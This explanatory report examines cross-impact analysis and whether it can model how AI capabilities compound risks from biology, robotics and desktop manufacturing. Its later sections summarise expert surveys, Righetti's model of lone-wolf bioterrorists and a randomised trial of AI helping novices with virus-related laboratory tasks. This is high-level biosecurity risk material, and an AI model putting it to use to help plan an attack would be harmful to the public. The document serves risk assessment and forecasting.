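# Can cross-impact analysis model how AI capabilities compound risks from other technologies?

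## What cross-impact analysis is and what it means for risks to compound

Cross-impact analysis is a forecasting method in which experts judge how much more or less likely one possible development would become if another happened. Analysts choose a list of developments, collect a judgment for every pair, and enter the judgments in a table. They then use the table to compute either revised probabilities for the developments or a set of plausible futures. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the method in 1966. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) lists later uses as varied as aircraft construction and the Canadian softwood lumber industry.

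Cross-impact analysis can partly model how AI capabilities compound the risks of other technologies, such as biology, robotics and manufacturing. It works well for chains of influence, in which an advance in AI makes an advance in robotics more likely, which in turn makes an accident or an attack more likely. It works poorly when two technologies do little harm separately but a great deal together, because the ordinary table records the effect of one development on another, not the joint effect of two on a third. Analysts can add entries for joint effects, but experts must then answer more questions, and harder ones. The numbers are also judgements about things that have not happened yet, and careful computation does not make them accurate.

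### From expert surveys to a card game

Gordon and Helmer came to the method from Delphi, a technique for surveying experts that Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed at the RAND Corporation. The experts answer separately and anonymously. The organisers then send round a summary, and anyone whose answer is far from the middle has to revise or defend it. *Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) gives the example of a panel on automation that estimated when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. After four rounds, the median answer was 1990, with the middle half of the answers between 1985 and 2000.

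That panel was one of six in Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), which collected answers from 82 people on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel forecast its own field, and no step in the procedure connected the automation panel's dates for clever machines with the weapons panel's dates for weapons. The weapons panel came close to a conditional forecast, but the condition was a policy rather than another technology. Its members gave one date for each weapon if things went on as they were and another if there was a crash programme, which at least halved the expected wait for more than half of the weapons. Gordon and Helmer's own critique of the study lists seven weaknesses, from drifting panel membership to ambiguous wording, but doesn't mention interactions between developments.

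Computer Sciences Corporation's *Study Plan to Identify Long Term National Telecommunications Needs and Priorities* (1974), a handbook for NASA, warns that Delphi assumes forecasts are independent of one another. When one event changes the likelihood of another, the analyst needs conditional probabilities, and the handbook offers cross-impact analysis as a way to use them. In *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, Panula-Ontto (2016) identifies the same gap as one motive for the earliest cross-impact techniques. Gordon recalls that he and Helmer began by asking whether a forecast could be based on people's ideas of how future events might affect one another.

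The first attempt at an answer was a card game called *Future*, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Corporation gave away as a promotion. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry, *Future, a game of strategy, influence and chance*, lists sixty event cards, a twenty-sided die and play money, and credits Hans Goldschmidt as a designer. Each card described a possible future event and gave its probability. A player rolled the die to determine whether the event happened. If it did, the player turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events changed. For instance, event 12 might become 10 percent more likely and event 53 might become 15 percent less likely. By the end, the cards were sorted into two stacks according to whether their events had happened. Players could also invest in an event they favoured, which represented research spending. Gordon remarks that the best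 investment might be a secondary event that made the one the player wanted more likely.

In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward programmed the approach at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their program expressed the strength of each link on a scale from −10 to +10, played the game many times and counted how often each event occurred. Many variants followed. Panula-Ontto compares eight, which differ in how they express links, whether they compute probabilities, whether their components are yes-or-no events or something more complex, and whether they model time. One of them, Julius Kane's KSIM, tracks continuous quantities instead of events, and Panula-Ontto doubts that it can answer the questions Gordon and Helmer had in mind. In his experience, few people know these methods well and fewer use them, possibly because practical software and clear documentation are lacking.

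### The vocabulary, with one example

An *event* is a development that either happens by a stated date or does not. Event A could be that, by the end of 2030, robots under AI control do routine laboratory work as reliably as trained technicians. Event B could be that, by the same date, at least ten companies rent out laboratories that run without human staff. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert gives A a 50% chance and B a 40% chance. These are *marginal probabilities*, the chances of each event when the expert assumes nothing about the other. If the expert thinks B would have a 60% chance in a world where A happens, that 60% is a *conditional probability*.

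Expert questionnaires need to keep this distinction clear. Gordon explains that the first cross-impact studies and some later ones asked for the probability of each event assuming the others had not occurred. In the example, B happens in 40 of the 100 futures, and 30 of those are among the 50 futures with A. B therefore happens in 10 of the 50 futures without A, so its probability without A is 20%, half its marginal probability of 40%.

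Some factors have more than two possible outcomes. For example, a rented laboratory's checks on its customers might be absent, voluntary or compulsory. Such a factor is called a *descriptor*, and each of its possible outcomes is a *state*. A *scenario* combines one outcome for every event or descriptor in the study, so A, B and the three-state descriptor make 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 scenarios. Roponen and Salo (2023) calculate in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* that eleven descriptors with three states each give 177,147 scenarios. That is far too many to ask anyone about one at a time, so the questions are about pairs instead. The answers go in a table called the *cross-impact matrix*, where each cell describes how one event or state changes the chances of another.

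A cell can hold the conditional probability itself or a measure of change. One such measure, the *cross-impact multiplier*, is the conditional probability divided by the marginal one, here 60/40 = 1.5. The multiplier is the same in both directions. The chance of A given B is 30/40, or 75%, which is also 1.5 times A's marginal 50%. The multiplier therefore does not show which event causes which, and Roponen and Salo note that it does not depend on which comes first in time either.

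The *odds ratio* uses odds, which are p/(1−p). When A happens, the odds of B rise from 40/60 to 60/40, a factor of 2.25. (Gordon divides by the initial odds. Statistics textbooks usually divide by the odds of B when A does not happen, which would give 6.) Multiplying odds cannot push a probability above 100%. Multiplying a 70% probability by 1.5 gives an impossible 105%, but multiplying the odds of the same event by 2.25 raises its probability to 84%.

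The literature uses "consistent" for two properties that are easy to confuse. Roponen and Salo apply the word both to scenarios and to a matrix that satisfies the laws of probability.

Probability judgements are *coherent* if a single probability distribution can satisfy them all. Suppose the expert had put the chance of B given A at 90%. A happens in 50 of 100 futures, so A and B would both happen in 45. But by the expert's own estimate, B happens in only 40. No distribution fits all three numbers, so the expert would have to change at least one.

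A *self-consistent scenario* is one in which every state is the one most favoured by the others. Suppose that access to the strongest AI models can be open or restricted, that customer checks at laboratories can be absent or compulsory, and that experts think caution in either place encourages caution in the other. Restricted access with compulsory checks is then self-consistent, and so is open access with no checks. Open access with compulsory checks is not self-consistent, but experts could still coherently give it a 15% chance of happening.

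Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Forecasts are *calibrated* when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about ten of fifty events forecast at 20% should happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 90% chance and treats them all as independent is coherent, but badly calibrated if only half of them happen.

### When two technologies compound a risk

In ordinary speech almost any connection between two dangers counts as compounding. A model needs something narrower. Two developments *compound* a risk when together they raise it by more than the sum of what each adds alone. Call the risk p₀ with neither technology, p₁ with only the first, p₂ with only the second and p₁₂ with both. The risk compounds if

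p₁₂ − p₀ > (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₀).

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance with neither technology, 3% with either one alone and 5% with both. Each technology adds two percentage points and the pair adds four, so the effects only add. Now suppose the chance is 2% with neither technology, 2% with either one alone and 6% with both. A regulator who examined each technology alone would find no added risk, but the combination adds four points. Yet if the technologies are independent and each has a 50% chance of being present, an ordinary cross-impact matrix would have the same entries in both cases.

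The verdict can change when the analyst compares effects as ratios instead of differences.

| Neither | Either alone | Both | Both, if differences add | Both, if ratios multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 5% | 9% |

If either technology alone triples a 1% risk, an analyst who multiplies the effects expects the two together to raise it to 9%. If the joint risk is only 5%, that analyst will conclude that the technologies partly offset each other. If it is 9%, the analyst will see no interaction, even though the pair adds eight percentage points and the separate effects add up to only four. The combination that raises a risk from 2% to 6%, when neither technology alone changes it, looks dangerous whether the analyst multiplies or adds.

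Differences in probability are a better guide for decisions than ratios, because expected harm is proportional to probability. In the 9% case, removing one technology lowers the risk by six percentage points if the other is present but only two if it is absent, which matters when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Multipliers and odds ratios are both ratios, so an analyst who collects them has to convert them to probabilities before drawing any conclusion about compounding.

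A technology can also raise a risk by making another technology more likely, which is not compounding by itself. In the laboratory example, technology B has a 20% chance without A and a 60% chance with it. Using the purely additive figures of 1%, 3%, 3% and 5%, the risk is 1.4% without A and 4.2% with it. Of the 2.8 percentage points that A adds, 2 come from A directly and 0.8 from the extra chance of B. The whole increase comes from separate effects and one link between two events, a kind of link that pairwise judgements capture well. Someone who saw only the totals might suspect a dangerous combination because the risk triples.

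### Three families of methods

Roponen and Salo sort cross-impact methods into three families, some of which are much more useful than others for studying how risks compound.

Simulation methods descend directly from the card game. A program decides at random whether each event happens, adjusts the odds of the remaining events after each one, and repeats the process many times. This makes it easy to see how a change to one event spreads to the others. Roponen and Salo object that rare scenarios, which may have the gravest consequences, turn up in only a tiny fraction of the runs. A scenario with a chance of one in 100,000 appears about ten times in a million runs. Large numbers of runs are easier to compute now than in 1968, but they don't improve the judgements used as inputs.

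Some cross-impact methods aim to estimate a probability for every possible scenario. Dalkey published one of the first in 1971, but it needs a matrix that already obeys the laws of probability, which experts find hard to supply. BASICS, a tool from the Battelle Memorial Institute, uses more abstract statements about impact rather than strict probabilities. Roponen and Salo's method accepts contradictory judgements and uses optimisation to derive scenario probabilities from them; they tried it in a study of 3D printing for the Finnish Defence Forces. An analyst can use scenario probabilities to measure compounding by finding the chance of a catastrophe under each combination of technologies and putting the four numbers into the inequality. But if experts were asked only about pairs, they may never have given an opinion on the combination.

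Structural methods do not use probabilities. Experts grade the strength of each link on a simple scale, and the analyst uses the grades to identify the most important factors or the most plausible scenarios. Examples include Michel Godet's MICMAC and *cross-impact balance analysis* (CIB), which scores influences on a scale such as −3 to +3 and looks for self-consistent scenarios. These methods are easy to use and good for exploring an unfamiliar subject, but Roponen and Salo point out that the results do not fit into probabilistic risk analysis. A score of +3 does not correspond to any number of percentage points, so analysts might use a structural study to decide where to look for compounding but could not use it to measure compounding.

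### A proposal to AI companies

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) suggest cross-impact analysis to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It is one of ten techniques they took from other industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They encourage companies to use it before especially important decisions, such as releasing a new model, starting with in-house experts and existing software and asking for probabilities where possible. They suggest using it to study competition. A company would test how its own release affects other events, namely rivals' releases, funding rounds and the founding of new companies. They also cite Kilian and colleagues (2023), who used the method to build scenarios of how AI might develop and spread around the world.

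Koessler and Schuett call cross-impact analysis "a very complex technique", warn that gathering and analysing the opinions can take several months, and report finding theoretical arguments for its accuracy but no empirical studies. They share the worry that simulations concentrate on likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes. They grade cross-impact analysis as only "encouraged", while Delphi is "strongly recommended". That ranking makes sense for a company that needs a probability for one event before a release date. It is less persuasive when the danger comes from a combination of events, because a Delphi panel will consider the combination only if the organisers think to ask about it.

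## Choosing the events, their wording and the time frame

A cross-impact study can also overlook a dangerous combination because, as Gordon warns, any influence missing from its list of events has no effect on the result. If analysts include AI tutoring for laboratory work but forget robotic laboratories, the output will look as complete as it would with both, and no later calculation will reveal the gap.

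A longer list of events helps, but it takes more of the experts' time. Each of n events can affect the n − 1 others, so experts have to make n² − n judgements. At two minutes per judgement, ten events take three hours (90 judgements) and forty take 52 hours (1,560 judgements). Gordon gives 10 to 40 events as the usual range and warns that experts are likely to tire before they finish.

Experts can avoid some of this work. A study that uses cross-impact multipliers needs only half the cells, because the multipliers are symmetric. Roponen and Salo also let their experts skip any pair of factors that have little bearing on each other. Descriptors raise the number of cells again, because experts must judge every state of one against every state of the other. Roponen and Salo's eleven three-state descriptors would fill 495 cells even after the halving.

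Another reason to keep a study of compounding to about ten events is the number of questions it adds. Asking how each pair of the other events jointly affects one catastrophe adds 36 questions to a ten-event study and 741 to a forty-event study.

### What makes an event usable

Analysts usually draft the list of events from published literature and expert interviews. They then merge similar events, drop some and reword the rest. The wording matters because experts who read an event differently will give different probabilities even if they agree about the future.

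Each event needs a date, and it is easy to get the date wrong. Gordon's worked example has five events in the chemical industry, one of which is a sixfold growth in the use of plastics from 1992. One table gives the probabilities for the year 2000, but the next repeats the same numbers under the heading 1985, seven years before the growth starts.

An event also needs a criterion that people can observe. Anyone with production figures could check the growth in plastics. Another event on Gordon's list is "increased governmental intervention in the process of innovation". Two experts could agree on every fact about the year 2000 and still disagree about whether that had happened.

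Events should not overlap. Gordon says that the analysis is simpler if the events are independent. Since the method is meant to study how events depend on each other, this advice makes more sense as a rule that no two events should be the same event under different names. Suppose three events on a list all describe the same advance in AI, and experts say that each doubles the odds of a catastrophe that has a 1% chance. In a simulation where all three happen first, the program doubles the odds three times and gets about 7.5%, when it should have doubled them once and got about 2%.

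Events should be defined at a level of detail that experts can judge. Roponen and Salo took ten draft factors to a four-hour workshop with specialists in 3D printing, who agreed that "progress in 3D manufacturing" should become two factors, printing speed and printing cost. A printer might become ten times faster without becoming cheaper, and an expert asked about "progress" would not know how to classify that outcome. With the factors separate, the study could set numerical ranges for 2035: printing would be up to 2, 2 to 10 or more than 10 times faster, and costs would fall by up to 50%, 50–90% or more than 90%. Some of the other factors stayed vague. One possible outcome for 3D-printed spare parts was "significant and well planned", which would be hard to check in 2035.

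Existing studies differ widely in how finely they divide technology. The Polycrisis Core Model, a study of interacting global crises, has "information technology" as its only digital descriptor, while Kilian and colleagues used 14 dimensions for AI alone. "Information technology" is too coarse for this report's question, because a virologist could say something about how AI tutoring affects the risk of an epidemic but hardly anything about how information technology does.

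### One broad AI event or several narrow ones

A single event such as "artificial general intelligence" is a poor choice for the list, because experts disagree about what the term means and it does not show how AI would reach a laboratory or a factory. A more detailed event can be even worse. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing survey of AI specialists and skilled forecasters, has used a "rapid progress" scenario in which AI writes prizewinning novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer, among other things. If AI could do all of that except write the novels, the scenario would be false as worded, but most of the danger would have arrived.

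Narrow events avoid this problem but tend to overlap, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. A reasonable compromise is to use one AI event for each way AI affects another technology, such as by teaching novices or operating robots. Analysts who also want to measure general progress can add one broad event. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports a survey that used both kinds. The survey asked when general intelligence would arrive and about near-term progress on one benchmark, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete.

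### Test scores and real-world effects

A benchmark score is easy to observe, but it may be a poor measure of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of the biology experts and skilled forecasters surveyed expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

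That summer Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial of whether such models help novices complete basic laboratory tasks. The 153 participants had eight weeks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of those with AI finished all three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. Forecasters therefore overestimated how much the models would help novices, even though they had expected the test score to be reached later than it was.

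For a study of risk, the real-world effect is the better event, because a high score does no harm in itself. But effects are slow and expensive to measure. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the AI and found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The trial is therefore good evidence about the models of 2025 but weaker evidence about current ones.

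An event worded as "a trial finds that AI helps novices" will not happen if nobody pays for a trial, however capable the models are. Analysts can instead define the event by what a trial would find, and name a panel to judge that if nobody has run one.

### Safeguards as events

Gordon suggests representing a policy either by changing the starting probabilities of the events it affects or by adding the policy as a new event. Adding an event is usually better for AI risks, because an expert who estimates the chance of an epidemic has to assume something about safeguards and will rarely state that assumption.

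Estimates of a risk can depend heavily on whether experts assume safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 1.25% annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% with protections against misuse of the AI models and compulsory screening by makers of synthetic DNA and RNA. Two experts who gave those two numbers might disagree only about whether the safeguards would exist. Treating the safeguards as separate events makes that disagreement visible. It also lets analysts include the effects of other events on the safeguards, as when a near miss prompts a new law. The 0.4% assumes both measures, so analysts who want to know how much each one reduces the risk need an event for each.

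### A horizon that events do not outrun

In AI, one of the chosen events can happen during the several months that Koessler and Schuett allow for a cross-impact study. Its probability is then 100%, so no other event can change it, and "the chance of an epidemic given this event" is just the chance of an epidemic. In a ten-event study, the 18 judgements that involve that event, out of 90, become useless.

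Mathematics gives the clearest recent example of an event happening long before its deadline. In 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

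A small change in wording gives a different answer. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035. Alpöge worked alongside the model and released the proof as computer code, so the Riemann proof counts for the panel's question but not for this one. The looser wording is better for a study of what AI can do, because journals add a delay unrelated to capability.

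Other AI milestones also came sooner than forecast. After an online discussion in March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI would not write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it more. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

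A horizon of three to five years seems about right for AI. With a fifteen-year horizon, an event that happens "by the deadline" could happen next spring or more than a decade from now, with very different consequences for the other events. A horizon much shorter than three years leaves little time for laws and factories to change. Even with a short horizon, AI may pass a threshold that is already close before the study collects its judgements, so analysts should check every event again just before that step. They can also replace a yes-or-no capability event with a descriptor that has several levels, as Roponen and Salo did with printing speed, so that the higher levels are still uncertain after AI passes the lowest one.

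### Five events for the end of 2030

The five events below are few enough to work through by hand, with 20 judgements to make and 32 possible scenarios. The criteria are illustrative, and the letter A has a new meaning here.

| Event, by the end of 2030 | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| **A**: an AI system can guide an untrained person through laboratory work | In a randomised trial, 25% of novices with the system would complete a standard set of tasks, against 5% with only the internet |
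| **R**: robotic laboratories take remote orders from unvetted customers | At least ten companies run experiments without checking who the customer is or what the work is for |
| **M**: desktop machines make biological or mechanical parts without a central supplier | A machine on general sale makes parts that only specialist suppliers could deliver in 2026 |
| **S**: strict checks on laboratory orders are in force | The United States, the European Union and China legally require laboratories and their suppliers to check customers and orders |
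| **H**: a human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 people in a year | Two public health authorities trace such an epidemic to a release, or those responsible credibly admit it |

Event A is still unresolved. Its thresholds come from a hypothetical result that Parry and colleagues put to their forecasters. The forecasters' median prediction was that 11% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2030. They were thinking of progress from the weak 2025 result, and the better advice from 2026 models is a reason to put the chance of A higher than their prediction suggests. "Laboratory work" is vague until the study names the tasks, because growing cells is a very different achievement from designing a new organism.

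R would already have happened if its wording did not include "unvetted". *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) describes such laboratories in use, and Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had an AI model design experiments for one of them. It is still uncertain who will be allowed to place orders.

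R could easily overlap with S. If S meant that no laboratory anywhere accepts an unchecked order, it would rule out R by definition, and experts would have no effect to judge. The criteria in the table define S by the law and R by what companies do. Both can happen, because some companies will operate in other countries or ignore the rules, so experts can estimate how much the law would reduce the practice.

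M is the weakest of the five events. Read literally, it has already happened, since hobbyists make mechanical parts on desktop 3D printers, so the criterion requires something that buyers cannot yet make themselves. The "or" in M is also a problem because any judgement about M and H mixes two answers. A machine that makes biological parts could matter a great deal for an epidemic, and one that makes metal brackets hardly at all. A full study should split M into two events, as the Finnish panel split its printing factor. With six events, the number of judgements would rise from 20 to 30.

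H has the clearest threshold, but its cause is the hardest to establish. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) is a useful model. It requires two declarations from authoritative sources or a credible admission, and it excludes any finding about the origin of COVID-19. However, it counts only engineered organisms and includes diseases of animals and plants, whereas H covers human epidemics from any deliberate or accidental release, even of a natural strain. Parry and colleagues define "human-caused" the same way as H, but their event also includes outbreaks that do $1 trillion of damage with fewer deaths. Analysts cannot use a probability from one of these questions for another without adjusting it.

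H also needs a clear time frame. An annual risk of 0.3%, the median expert's baseline in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, comes to about 1.2% over the four years from 2027 to 2030 if the risk stays constant. An expert who answers for one year instead of four will therefore understate the risk by a factor of about four. Investigators may need years to trace an outbreak, so the study could count deaths up to the end of 2030 but accept findings about the cause until the end of 2032.

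The list leaves out vaccines and the protections that AI companies build into their models, both of which could change H considerably. They affect the five-event matrix only through each expert's unstated assumptions. Adding them as events would raise the number of judgements to 42, still less than half of what Gordon's smallest usual study requires.

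## Evidence for the links from AI to biology, robotics and manufacturing

The five-event study needs 20 judgements, and some of them can rest on more than opinion. A link is *measured* if someone has run an experiment or collected data on it, *elicited* if experts have put a number on it in a survey, and *guessed* if people have argued for it without a number.

Nobody can measure the whole of a link to H, the epidemic, because that would require a record of epidemics with and without the technology. An experiment can show whether AI helps a novice in a laboratory, but someone still has to judge how often such help would lead to an epidemic. Most experiments on AI and biology therefore help estimate the marginal probability of event A, the chance that AI can guide an untrained person through laboratory work. They provide less evidence about how A would affect other events.

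### What experts expect AI to do to epidemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of the link from AI to epidemics. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both laboratory biology and biosecurity.

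Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates under 13 conditions about what AI could do. The experts' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under the condition that AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test by early 2026. Some of the other conditions raised the median about as much, and the generalists gave similar answers.

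Dividing 1.5% by 0.3% gives 5, which is a cross-impact multiplier if the 0.3% is a marginal probability. It seems to be one. A chart in the institute's summary labels the baseline "unconditionally", so the 0.3% should already allow for the chance that AI would reach these capabilities. If the experts had instead pictured a world in which AI stayed weak, 5 would overstate the multiplier. (Whether the two figures are coherent is a separate question.)

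The factor of 5 is also a ratio of two medians, and it may not match the change in any one expert's estimate. For example, if one expert moves from 0.1% to 1.5%, another from 0.3% to 0.6% and a third from 1% to 2%, the median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. Yet the first expert's estimate rose fifteenfold and the other two only doubled.

OpenAI's o3 model later met the condition about virologists, which allows a rough check of the earlier conditional answers. Parry and colleagues then surveyed 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) about a slightly broader event in the same year. If the earlier answers were right, the median forecast should have been near 1.5%, but it was 0.3%. The respondents were mostly different kinds of specialist, and some may not have heard about o3's score. Still, the gap suggests that forecasters react more strongly to a capability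 when they imagine it than when it arrives, and that 5 is probably too high.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the hypothetical trial result behind event A, in which 25% of the group with AI succeeded, against 5% of the group without it. The median risk was 0.7% given that result, 0.3% if AI gave no such advantage, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded.

The multiplier is the risk if A happens divided by the marginal risk, which is the average of the risks with and without A, weighted by their probabilities. If A has a 30% chance, the marginal risk is 70% × 0.3% + 30% × 0.7% = 0.42%, and the multiplier is 0.7/0.42, or about 1.7. Dividing 0.7% by 0.3% gives about 2.3, which is too high because 0.3% is the risk without A, not the marginal risk.

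These are the best available numbers for the link from A to H because they concern what people can do in a laboratory, not how a model scores on a test. But they are still estimates elicited from forecasters. Before the trial results came out, the middle half of the forecasters' baseline answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That spread matters more than whether the multiplier is 2 or 5.

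### Righetti's model of a small group of attackers

An analyst can also break the link into steps and estimate each one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for "lone wolves", one to five people acting without direction from an organisation or state. The model multiplies the number of people of a given type by four rates: the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of that group who would also get past practical obstacles such as detection, the share who would try in a given year, and the share of attacks that would start an epidemic. Multiplying the result by the deaths per epidemic gives the expected harm.

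He compares today's risk with the risk in a future where AI has crossed two thresholds and there are no new safeguards. The first is crossed when a randomised laboratory trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. The second is crossed when AI helps them write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory.

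| Righetti's central estimates | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, today, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
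| Would try each year, with AI, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Righetti puts the chance that an attack starts an epidemic at 20% in both cases. Multiplying down each column, adding the results and taking 20% of the total gives an annual risk of about 0.16% today and 1.1% with AI. Righetti's own simulations, which draw each number from a range, give 0.15% and about 1.0%. His 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% today and from 0.15% to 13% with AI.

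In the model, biologists with PhDs are fewer than one in a thousand people but account for about three quarters of today's risk. With AI, science and engineering graduates account for about 60% of the risk.

The model contains a clear case of compounding. Righetti assumes that AI makes more people able to build a virus and also makes more of them willing to try, because success looks more likely. Changing one assumption at a time, using the figures in the table, separates the two effects.

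| What AI changes | Annual risk | Added to today's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16% | – |
| Ability only | 0.69% | 0.53 points |
| Willingness only | 0.20% | 0.04 points |
| Both | 1.14% | 0.97 points |

Separately the two changes add 0.57 percentage points, and together they add 0.97. Any model that multiplies ability by willingness will give a result of this kind, so it is not a discovery about terrorism. Righetti warns that such interactions will be hard to measure and that ignoring them could lead to a large underestimate, which seems right. But both changes in his model come from AI. The model does not represent robotic laboratories or desktop machines separately, although an analyst could add them by changing the share of people able to make a virus.

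Righetti took the laboratory and planning rates from interviews, comparisons with other fields and forecasting surveys. His estimate of how often people would try is much less reliable. One of his methods assumes about two relevant attempts in 30 years, and records of foiled or abandoned plots are incomplete. His assumption that AI help would double that rate among graduates is a guess.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their median risk estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, a factor of 6, compared with Righetti's 7. The multipliers of 5, 6 and 7 are not independent results, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates, and the superforecasters came from the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study, whose data Righetti also used.

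Righetti's percentages cannot be used directly in the cell from A to H. He counts any epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, a much lower threshold than H's 100,000 in one year. But he excludes epidemics caused by accidents, larger groups or states, all of which could cause H.

His third threshold shows a limit of yes-or-no events. If AI also helps people find new dangerous viruses, the annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to about 52,000 because the epidemics would be deadlier. A matrix with H as its only harm would leave out most of that change. AI already has some ability to design viruses. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* (2026) reports a study in *Science* in which AI designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses do not infect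 people, and designing one that infects people and spreads is a different problem.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site's randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is the largest attempt to measure whether AI gives novices laboratory skills. The 153 participants used either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

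Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find methods and choose materials from an inventory themselves. They could try each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI being a serious hindrance and with AI more than doubling success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that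 AI made no difference.

The smaller results lean in AI's favour. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on the core sequence by 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.4.

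Event A requires a factor of five, well outside that range. The trial is therefore good evidence that A had not happened by the summer of 2025, though it does not show whether AI helped at all.

One explanation for why the models helped so little is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can hardly get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But Rodriguez and colleagues went through the participants' notebooks and found that many of the failures came from bad choices that a better model could have prevented. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials for one task, and only 12 completed it. However, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29 raises the success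 rate at the bench from 21% to as much as 41%.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that laboratory inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. They base this on their team's combined experience of about 60 years, so this report classes it as a guess, though an informed one.

The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Success in the trial would therefore not have meant that somebody could make a virus at home.

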